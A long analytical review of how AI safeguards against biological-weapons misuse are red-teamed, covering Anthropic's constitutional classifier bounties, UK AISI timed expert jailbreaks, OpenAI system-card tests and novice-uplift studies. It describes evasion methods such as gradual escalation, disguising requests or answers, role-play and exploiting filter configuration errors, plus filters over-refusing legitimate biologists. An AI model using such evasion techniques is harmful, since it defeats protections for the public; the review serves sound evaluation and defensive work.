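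People and a search program attacked the same 29 scenarios, each pairing a model with a defence. The program kept a pool of attack texts, had a language model vary them, and retained the ones that worked best. With up to 800 queries per scenario, it succeeded in 69% of them. The participants as a group succeeded in all 29 with fewer queries. Only three people attempted every scenario. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program.

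Repetition helps explain the group's perfect score. When GPT-5 Mini ran behind either of two simple prompt-based defences, between 0.2% and 0.9% of the participants' submissions succeeded. If each submission had an independent 0.2% chance, 500 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real submissions are not independent, and many people kept submitting for reasons other than difficulty because the contest paid for the shortest successful attack. Still, hundreds of people made a very large number of attempts at each target, while the program had only one run at each.

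Other conditions favoured the program. Against some defences it received the detector's confidence score after every try, whereas participants did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Nasr and colleagues also note that people put very different amounts of effort into different scenarios. They expect that several independent runs would have helped the program considerably, because its results varied a lot from run to run. In their wider tests, automated attacks that they adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero. They still conclude that human red-teaming remains necessary, because automated methods do not yet find every weakness.

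*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports nearly the opposite result, using records from Crucible, an online collection of AI hacking challenges. Counting each pairing of a user and a challenge once, users solved 47.6% of the challenges they attempted manually and 69.5% of those on which they used any automation.

| Approach | Share solved |
|---|---|
| Manual only | 47.6% |
| Manual and automated combined | 63.1% |
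| Automated only | 76.9% |

Only 3–5% of users automated anything. They were probably more skilled than the rest, and they could choose the challenges where a script would help. Those who combined manual and scripted attacks may have turned to scripts only after failing by hand, which would make the combination look worse than it is. Because people also wrote the scripts, the figures compare people who used tools with people who didn't, and are weak evidence of how a program would perform with no one steering it.

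*MultiBreak* makes a third kind of comparison, between conversations written by people and conversations written by models. Song and colleagues trained models to write attack conversations and kept the 10,389 that worked against a panel of target models. Against a small DeepSeek model, their success rate was more than 50% higher than that of the next best dataset, Scale AI's human-written one. But the researchers replayed the human conversations word for word, which removed a skilled tester's main advantage, the ability to react to the target's last answer. The human testers had also written their messages for other models, whereas Song and colleagues selected conversations that worked across several.

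None of these studies compared skilled people with the best conversational programs on the same biology questions with equal time. The programs have also improved since the 2025 comparisons. In November 2026, Chang and Varakantam announced that Cisco would add Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, to its red-teaming product. One contestant's two-scenario lead over a 2025 search program is weak evidence that a person would still beat an attacker built on a model like that.

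## Anthropic's classifiers and the bounties for breaking them

Cisco tested the 15 models without the filters they would have in a finished product. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has published detailed accounts of its own filters and offered prizes to people who could get past them. In the first public challenge, in February 2025, nobody got through for five days, and then four entrants did.

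### A written list and two filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier safeguard based on a document that Anthropic calls a constitution. The constitution lists, in ordinary English, the kinds of content the classifiers should allow and the kinds they should block. For the bookshop assistant, it might allow questions about an author's life or a novel's setting and forbid naming the culprit. Listing allowed content is meant to stop the classifiers from blocking everything near the forbidden subject.

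The researchers turn the list into training examples in four steps:

1. A model that Anthropic has trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests in every category, and then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Programs translate, paraphrase and restyle these examples, sometimes in the manner of known jailbreaks.
3. The same kind of model writes new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. Some of them run over several turns.
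4. The researchers add ordinary harmless material from contractors.

They then train two filters on the result. The input filter checks what the user sends before the main model replies. After each token of the reply, the output filter estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold. If a new threat appears, the developers can edit the list, generate fresh examples and retrain the filters without changing the main model.

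The main part of the output filter's training loss is a sum over every position t in the reply:

loss = Σ −[ y log pₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ) ]

Here y is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if not, and pₜ is the estimate after t tokens. For a harmful reply, an estimate of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss and an estimate of 0.9 adds only 0.1, so training favours an early alarm. The alarm usually came early enough, but among 10,000 test attacks, Sharma and colleagues found 117 in which the user would have seen harmful content before the output filter stopped the reply.

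### Why the output filter can catch an escalated conversation

Gradual escalation can get past a filter that checks messages one at a time, but the attacker still needs the model to write the forbidden answer, and the output filter checks that answer. The bookshop customer's five messages may all pass, but the paragraph that names the murderer is much the same whichever questions led to it.

A filter that reads only the answer has the advantage that earlier turns of the conversation cannot affect it. Bullwinkel and colleagues had found that the same harmful answer looked less harmful in the main model's internal representations when it followed the earlier turns of a Crescendo conversation.

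An output filter that sees only the answer misses answers whose meaning depends on the question. If a customer asks which character in a novel killed the heiress and the assistant replies, "The gardener," the filter has no reason to block those two words. The input filter might have caught the question, but an attacker could disguise a question so that it passes the input filter and produces an answer that passes the output filter.

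### The private bounty

Anthropic first tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red teamers and newcomers. Sharma and colleagues count 183 participants as active because they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. The test lasted two months. The researchers estimate from usage logs that it involved 4,720 hours of work, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on participants' own reports of their hours, so it may be too high.

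Participants received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and a description of how the system worked. They had to find one method that got answers to all ten. They could win up to $15,000, depending on how many questions a report answered. A grading program compared each answer with those of a Claude model without safeguards, and counted the answer if it earned at least half as many points. For most of the programme, participants could learn which answers had passed and resubmit once.

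None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

One report seemed to succeed on everything because a programming error in the software around the output filter let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the output.

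The high-scoring entries mostly hid the question's harmful purpose or collected points through very long answers. None of the successful entries used well-known universal jailbreaks that leave the purpose visible. Participants also tried gradual escalation, but this wasn't one of the two main strategies in the highest-scoring reports. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people had exploited the grading more than the filters, and that many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's. That may be right, but an attacker could also exploit dual-use biology by rewording a question until it looks harmless, so I would not attribute all of these successes to the grader.

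The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so the bounty tested a system that Anthropic could not have offered to customers.

### Does a partial jailbreak matter?

Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, objected in February 2025 that the goal was too narrow, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps.

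Sharma and colleagues justify their goal with a simplified model of a novice who must complete every step of a long technical process. The novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on the best participant's results, they assume full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest, so the average chance per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, they calculate that the filters cut the novice's chance of finishing by a factor of about 100,000.

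The size of the reduction depends heavily on the number of steps. Over ten steps, the same assumptions give 0.95¹⁰ = 60% without filters and 0.77¹⁰ = 7% with them, about an eightfold reduction. The researchers acknowledge that real novices can also ask again when a step fails. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for short tasks and for people who already know most of what they need. Anthropic's later tests partly addressed it by counting any attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions.

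### The automated test and the price of a usable version

For the next version, Anthropic used smaller filters, expanded the list of allowed content and narrowed the subject to chemical weapons. It then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts. According to Anthropic's web summary of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% succeeded against Claude's refusal training alone and 4.4% succeeded with the filters added.

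The attacks included techniques that the researchers had kept out of the filters' training data. But the programs had built the attacks in advance and, unlike the people in the bounty, did not adapt them to the filters' responses.

Another comparison used a sample of prompts from the bounty. These prompts succeeded 16% of the time on a model without refusal training and 14% of the time on the ordinary model, so refusal training made very little difference. Adding the input filter brought the rate down to 2%, and adding both filters brought it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low probably because participants had changed the questions so much that even an unguarded model seldom gave the forbidden answer.

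The new version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. It also required 23.7% more computation. Both figures are for a filter that covers only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the broader list from the bounty, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

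### Five days in February

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, presented in order as levels. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of work. Two days in, it added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

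Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. Another came close, but had to supply parts of the last answer and adjust the method for other questions. The other two got answers to every question, but had no one method that worked for all of them. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 in total.

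The winning approaches mostly disguised the wording of the request or the answer, or set the request inside a role-play. As in the private bounty, text unlike what the filters had been trained to recognise worked better than a forbidden request in plain words. The automated grader declined to mark about 1% of submissions, and a second marking would have changed the outcome for 0.26%.

Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from the grader whether an answer was good enough, but a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, while in normal service it could watch for users who repeatedly triggered them and patch the weakness.

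The first argument works well for novices but is weaker for anyone with the training to judge an answer. The second depends on monitoring that the challenge did not test, but it fits the timing. Four entrants needed more than five days of open attack, and a company that noticed the attempts could have responded in that time.

### A filter that reads both sides

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports more weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter a request across harmless-looking text, or have the model disguise its answer. Both methods exploit the separation between the two filters, but they also make the model perform worse. On a test of graduate-level science questions, two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues still considered the attacks a concern, because the difference between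 the two results suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Their main change was to replace the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the reply together with the conversation so far, as the model writes it. In the bookshop example, it would check "The gardener" together with the question about the heiress. The classifier needed no special training, because the existing input filter worked when the researchers gave it the reply as well.

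This took 50% more compute to run than the old pair, so the researchers split the work into stages. In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the main model's internal representations. The main model has already computed these, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a medium-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues put the probe at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate filter.

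The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, where a separate language model scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35. That is below a threshold of 0, so the user gets the reply. A false alarm in the first stage therefore leads to a little more computing instead of a refusal. The two detectors also tend to make different mistakes, which is why the combination beat either alone on about 7,000 recorded attacks.

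Two training exchanges may share the same harmless opening before one of them turns harmful. A loss that treats every token alike then pushes the probe's estimate for the shared opening towards 50%. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weighted each position in the loss by how strongly its averaged score pointed to harm. If three positions have averaged scores of −3, −3 and 2, their weights are proportional to e⁻³, e⁻³ and e², so the last position gets about 99% of the weight. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

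### What the later bounties found

Anthropic tested four classifier designs, with maximum bounties ranging from $25,000 to $35,000. Participants again looked for one method that worked on eight weapons questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak got answers with that much detail to all eight.

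| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Computing, relative to the first design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

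The finders reported that the four universal jailbreaks against the first design took an average of 27 hours each. The one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Red-teamers attacked the final version for an estimated 1,736 hours, and its single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

A rate calculated from one success is very uncertain. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the exchange classifier's rate, the chance of one or none would have been about half. So the bounties give fair evidence that the final version is better than the first design, but almost no evidence that it is more robust than the two in between. Its clear advantage over those two is that it takes less compute to run. The rule changes did not favor the final version, since participants in the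 last two rounds had higher top prizes and could see earlier questions with their marking schemes.

Cunningham and colleagues qualify the zero for the two-stage design in a footnote, noting that expert red teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounties attract capable people but don't measure what a small expert team can do. The UK AI Security Institute's timed tests come closer to measuring that.

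Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra compute and an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the first design in the table, which refused 0.073% of traffic, the drop is about a third.

### More conversation is not always better

Reading more of a conversation can make a filter work worse. Sheta and colleagues found this in September 2026 with their detector, which had done much worse once the harmless conversations were realistic. The detector looks only at the user's messages and uses the main model's gradients, which measure how that model's weights would have to change to make it comply. With realistic harmless conversations, it worked best reading one message at a time and got worse as the researchers gave it more of the history. Their explanation is that harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one.

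The detector also failed on automated Crescendo conversations, the attack it was most important to catch. It scored 0.50 at separating 149 successful attacks from harmless chats, no better than guessing. When given longer stretches of conversation, it ranked the attacks as less suspicious than ordinary chats. On a second model, it was again close to guessing, though it did best there when given the whole history.

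These results do not apply directly to Anthropic's filters, which are trained on examples of whole exchanges and also check the reply. They do suggest that the reply is the most important part to check, because a successful escalation can keep every user message close to ordinary conversation and can then be detected only from the model's own text.

### Who pays for the false alarms

The refusal rate over all traffic is a poor measure of how often biologists are refused, because most people never ask about biology. In a hypothetical example, a rate of 0.05% means 50 refusals in 100,000 conversations. If 200 of those conversations come from working biologists, who receive 40 of the refusals, the filter blocks one in five of their conversations. There are signs that refusals are concentrated in this way. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions, and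 Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

The problem became much more visible with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with filters that blocked almost all biology. When a filter fired, the system sent the request to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users complained that harmless questions set off the filters and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

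Anthropic rewrote the list over several weeks, with advice from outside experts, and retrained the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut diverted biology requests by about 85%. Most of the drop was in health questions, education and clinical work. The system still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic accepts that this leaves the model unusable for professional biology research.

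Anthropic defends the original setting by pointing to tests showing that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that was not available elsewhere. It argues that misuse could be catastrophic, whereas a false alarm is a nuisance, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Anthropic offers scientists a verification programme with more permissive filters.

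I find the first argument reasonable for a model at that level, but it lets a private company judge which researchers are legitimate. Credentials do not settle that question. In September 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

People still argued about whether the broad filters worked. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have broken the safeguards soon after the launch, and Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak.

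### Where the filter does not run

A filter doesn't change the main model, so someone who persuades the model to comply will still get it to write the answer, which the filter then has to block. Sharma and colleagues treat leaving the model unchanged as a strength, since developers can add or update a filter without retraining. They also present the filter as one layer among several and recommend monitoring and quick repairs alongside it. The model's own refusals gave little protection in Anthropic's automated test, where they stopped 14% of attacks.

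That makes it important that the filter is always on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes a company risk report disclosing that the filters for biological weapons had not run on exchanges with contractors for 11 months. Contractors are a smaller group than the public, and Anthropic presumably knows more about them, so the danger was probably lower than the figure of 133 million suggests. No bounty would have found the gap, because it had nothing to do with how hard the filters were to beat. Similarly, nobody had designed the private bounty to look for the 128-token error. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the system end to end, because a configuration mistake can undo a perfect classifier.

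Anyone who runs a copy of an open-weight model can leave out the filter. Anthropic also relies on monitoring and quick repairs, which work only when a company controls access to the model. The evidence from the bounties therefore applies only to models that a company hosts, and only to services where the company has turned the filters on.

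## Expert testing of biological safeguards by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, measures how long its own experts take to break a safeguard, whereas a bounty tests whether any outsider can break it for a prize. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, its experts have found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested.

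### Why the institute counts hours

The testers always succeeded in the end, so a success rate would give every system the same score, but the hours of expert work required still differed between systems. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, explained that the team looks for universal jailbreaks because a single harmful reply differs from a recipe that someone can use again and again over a long process.

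An attacker has to find a universal method only once. Suppose the bookshop sells 50 detective novels, and a tester needs half an hour to get each ending out of the assistant separately, or 25 hours in total. A universal method that takes seven hours to find and two minutes per novel to apply gets all 50 endings in under nine hours.

The measure assumes a skilled attacker who knows the published attacks and can work undisturbed. AISI expects a novice to need far longer. The measure also counts only human time. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes the team sending thousands of automated prompts to a system that had refused a request, until it answered. Two jailbreaks that each took seven expert hours could therefore use very different amounts of computing. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric" and said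 his team was working on better ones.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's best-known result compares two unnamed systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. Its experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests on both. Jailbreaking the first system took 10 minutes because a publicly known weakness worked. The second required a new method and took more than seven hours, a difference AISI's summaries give as "40x".

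The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the 40-fold gap as an improvement "between model generations". AISI says only that the two systems came out six months apart, not whether the same company made them. If different companies made them, part of the gap could reflect an existing difference between developers. Davies reported that, among the latest models from different developers, some took his team about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

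Two systems are also weak evidence of a trend. Suppose each time came from a single attempt, and the tester had the same chance of success in every minute of work. If the systems were equally strong, the second attempt would take at least 42 times as long as the first in one case out of 43. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Under these assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. Differences in skill between testers would widen it.

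The ten-minute figure also covers only the time an expert took to apply a publicly known attack, while the seven-hour figure includes the search for a new one.

### Compliance, accuracy and use by a novice

AISI warns that the times in this comparison show when a model started to comply, which "does not capture whether information is accurate or accessible to a novice". Elsewhere in the publication, AISI states that its universal jailbreaks reliably extract forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

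The two statements are compatible. AISI measured success by compliance when it compared the two systems, but it required answers nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's when it compared developers, topics and types of access. By that stricter test, the best jailbreaks avoid the loss of accuracy that Anthropic found with some disguises.

An attacker with a perfect jailbreak would still get some wrong answers, because even an unguarded model makes mistakes, and a novice would have trouble spotting them. On AISI's hard biology questions, people with PhDs scored 38%, and the best models of 2025 scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%. Those questions cover general biology and laboratory work, not the forbidden requests, so the figure is only a rough guide to accuracy on those requests. AISI's accuracy finding therefore deals with half of its warning, and doesn't settle whether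 a novice could use the answers.

### Strong protection in a few places

Biology is one of the most heavily safeguarded subjects. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, cover only particular subjects. Coverage has gaps even within a subject, and AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

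AISI attributes these differences to how much effort companies put into their defences. It found that models' capability was only weakly related to their resistance to attack in a public contest it ran with Gray Swan AI. Models' scores on a test of graduate-level science accounted for about 10% of the variation in their resistance to the contestants' attacks (R² = 0.097).

The trend was slightly positive, as Davies pointed out, with a correlation of about 0.31. The contest covered many kinds of malicious request, so the result may not hold for biology alone. It also shows only that capability explains little, and the case for company effort rests on AISI's experience with individual systems, such as the jump to seven hours after developers added more layers of protection. AISI adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if a weaker model monitors it.

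### Outside tests of OpenAI's systems

AISI doesn't name the systems behind the times it reports, but OpenAI has published details of the institute's work in 2025 on GPT-5 and on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. Both products combine refusal training with two monitors. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the answer.

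The table combines results from OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. FAR.AI is a research organisation that tests AI safeguards.

| System | Testers | Effort | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 16 experienced red teamers with biosafety-related PhDs | Not given in hours | 179 submissions, 16 above OpenAI's risk threshold |
| ChatGPT agent | FAR.AI | 40 hours | 3 partial weaknesses |
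| ChatGPT agent | AISI | 4 rounds of attack and repair | 7 universal attacks |
| GPT-5 | 19 people with PhDs in biology | About 380 hours | 46 reports, 3 with practically useful content |
| GPT-5 | FAR.AI | 80 hours | Partial weaknesses, and one possible full bypass with much worse answers |
| GPT-5 | Gray Swan participants | 28,367 attempts | 277 successful reports (0.98% of attempts) |
| GPT-5 | AISI | Repeated rounds from May to August | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which passed every layer |

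The 19 biologists produced a report for every 8.2 hours of work, which is close to AISI's seven hours but measures a much weaker result. Most of their reports contained some forbidden content, but OpenAI thought only three contained anything practically useful, or one for every 127 hours. OpenAI says its monitor would have blocked all three. The company also reviewed 60 of the Gray Swan successes and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

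These judgements are about recorded attacks, so they don't show how the monitor would have held up against an attacker who saw it block an answer and tried something else.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5's training alone produced safe responses to 92.1% of difficult prompts from earlier expert red-teaming. On a separate set of hard cases, its reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of what it should have blocked. If the two safeguards failed independently, about 1.3% of such prompts would get past both (7.9% × 16.2%). The real protection is probably weaker, because attackers look for prompts that defeat both. The monitor also gets in the way of honest users, since about 35% of what it flagged on the hard cases should have been allowed.

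OpenAI patched all seven of AISI's attacks on ChatGPT agent, and it dealt with each of the 16 high-scoring submissions by changing the product or deciding that its policy allowed the content. When it published the GPT-5 card, it was still patching the one attack that had passed every layer. The published results are hard to interpret as a measure of the final product because they describe versions that OpenAI then changed.

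### Help that a real attacker would not have

AISI was the only group in the table that got past all of GPT-5's layers with good answers. It also had the most help. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists what the institute received:

- prototypes of the safeguards
- versions of the models with some protections removed
- internal policy on biological misuse
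- the monitors' written reasoning
- a test environment in which OpenAI had switched off account bans

This access makes it impossible to tell how much of AISI's success came from skill. But it suited the purpose of the tests, which was to find weaknesses quickly so that OpenAI could fix them. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some concerned faulty settings that let inputs or outputs bypass moderation, the same sort of error that Anthropic found in its private bounty.

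Switching off the bans probably affects the time measure most. OpenAI reports that, by the end of the work, developing any universal attack on the full system triggered many moderation flags. In a separate GPT-5 campaign, the system blocked testers on average once every four messages. At that rate, an attack that took 200 messages to develop would trigger about 50 blocks, and a real attacker might lose the account long before the seven hours were up.

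OpenAI tested its enforcement process on two days of traffic from the ChatGPT agent red-teaming. The process queued every active tester for high-risk review, and staff banned them all. A real attacker might last longer, because testers working for the company have less reason to avoid notice. Still, for a hosted product, the number of flags before a jailbreak might be a better measure than the hours it takes to find one.

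### Bounties with private results

OpenAI also pays for universal jailbreaks. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions from a new chat, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) used the same challenge. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private programme and raised the top reward to $50,000.

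OpenAI's 2025 bounty rules favoured a single prompt that worked on every question. A tester who had to steer the conversation differently for each question, as the Scale AI testers often did, could not win the top prize. Participants also had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all findings, so OpenAI's bounties, unlike Anthropic's, give outsiders no figures for hours or attempts to compare with AISI's.

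### Results on 2026 models

Published results for newer models contain fewer numbers on biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that expert red teamers could still make the model itself fail on biological misuse with sustained effort, but that the safety classifier identified the important jailbreaks and the final version blocked them. It doesn't report the hours spent or a success rate.

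The same card does give a time for cybersecurity, where AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration error in the version it provided kept AISI from checking whether the changes worked. Six hours is much longer than the ten minutes Davies's team had needed outside biology on an earlier model, which suggests strong protection has spread to at least one other subject.

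OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated attacks on a model released in September 2026. Some of the attackers hold conversations and adapt to the model's replies. OpenAI ran the attacks without the model's production classifiers. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no harmful help in any of them, so the test gets harder as n grows.

Astra did better than its predecessors on this test, and OpenAI had not used these attackers to train it. Astra also resisted a fixed set of hostile prompts, some of them about biology, much better than earlier models did. That comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement because attackers had designed the prompts to defeat the older models. Neither test measures how long a skilled person would need to get past the safeguards.

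### What happens after someone publishes

One published jailbreak can cut the time anyone needs to get past a system's safeguards to minutes, as it did for the first of the two systems AISI tested. Even without publication, having more attackers shortens the time to the first success. If one expert needs seven hours on average, with the same constant chance of success as before, the first of ten experts working separately would succeed after about 42 minutes on average. The seven-hour figure therefore describes one expert starting from nothing. After a jailbreak is found, protection depends on how fast the developer notices and fixes it, which is why OpenAI monitors social media and its own traffic for jailbreaks.

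Automation could also reduce the expert hours an attack takes. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As such tools improve, a low number of expert hours may mean the attacker spent more on computing. Davies expects attacks to keep growing more sophisticated as defences do.

### Open-weight models

Fixes and extra monitors don't protect a model that people have already downloaded, and AISI reports that basic techniques cheaply remove the model's trained refusals. The institute's experts broke such models much faster than well-defended hosted ones, 15 times faster according to the summary published with Davies's talk.

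AISI argues that safeguards on hosted models still provide an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. In December 2025, it estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in general capability. In 2026, it found that recent open models performed as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If biology follows the same pattern, even a perfect safeguard on the leading hosted model would delay misuse by well under a year unless open models had some protection of their own.

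Filtering the training data is the most promising protection. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models, which work with biological sequences instead of ordinary text. It reported in October 2026 that filtering was effective and selective, but that the protection might not survive if someone downloads the model and trains it further.

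## What novices and ordinary users obtained

Most of the people in the expert tests either broke AI safeguards professionally or held a doctorate in biology. Someone with neither background might never get past a refusal, or might get an answer and be unable to use it. Two studies published in February 2026 compared biology beginners who had language models with beginners who had only the internet. The models helped a great deal with written questions but made no clear difference to the main laboratory result.

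### Written and coding tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested two groups on work done entirely at a computer. The first group was ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. The second group was 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds who could program. Most did a single long coding task, either with models or without.

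The tasks came from eight sets, with time limits from 1.5 to 13 hours. People with models could use several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and could check one against another. People without them searched the web with AI features turned off.

Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The headline result presents this odds ratio as 4.16 times the accuracy, but accuracy rose about three and a half times. Novices without models were right about 5% of the time, which is odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or a probability of about 18%, so novices with models still got more than four questions in five wrong.

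| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One coding task from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% | no data |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | no data |

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the comparison favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes on the same tests, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Long-Form Virology was the only set on which models did not help. Everyone in that test received the published paper the task was based on, and the researchers suspect that this removed most of the advantage of having a model to find it.

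Novices using models also scored lower on a molecular biology test than the models did alone, at 25.3% compared with 49.2%. When novices with models said they were 100% confident in an answer, they were right about 45% of the time.

### What the 89.6% figure measures

Zhang, Knight and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. They conclude that current safety techniques hardly hinder dangerous use. The way they collected the figure makes it weaker evidence than it sounds.

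After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone. The suggested topics included moments when they felt stuck and times when a model was unhelpful or frustrating, but not refusals or safeguards. A language model then labelled these notes from a list. One label, "jailbreak difficulty", was for participants who reported struggling with safety filters, refusal messages or guardrails. It was applied to 10.4% of participants, and the 89.6% figure is the share who did not receive it.

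A participant who was refused, took the question to another model and didn't mention the refusal therefore counts as having had no difficulty. So does a participant who never asked anything a model would refuse, which may be common, since many questions were about ordinary laboratory problems.

Other results suggest that the labels are rough. The labelling model marked "LLM refusal" for 24.7% of participants with models and for 22.1% of those without, even though the second group had no model that could refuse a request. The published percentages are consistent with a denominator of 77, but only 57 people took part, so the unit was probably not a person.

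At least some of the safeguards worked. When the researchers gave the Long-Form Virology task directly to four models, two refused most or all of the prompts. A novice with several models to choose from may not have needed to jailbreak any of them. The 89.6% figure supports a narrower claim, that few novices found the safeguards enough of an obstacle to write about. Some participants had experience testing models or writing prompts, so not all of these biology novices were new to AI.

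### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with goals but no protocols. Of the participants, 77 could use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 had the internet only. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

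The main outcome was completing three tasks: keeping cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a laboratory virus that carries a gene for a fluorescent protein. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three, a difference well within chance.

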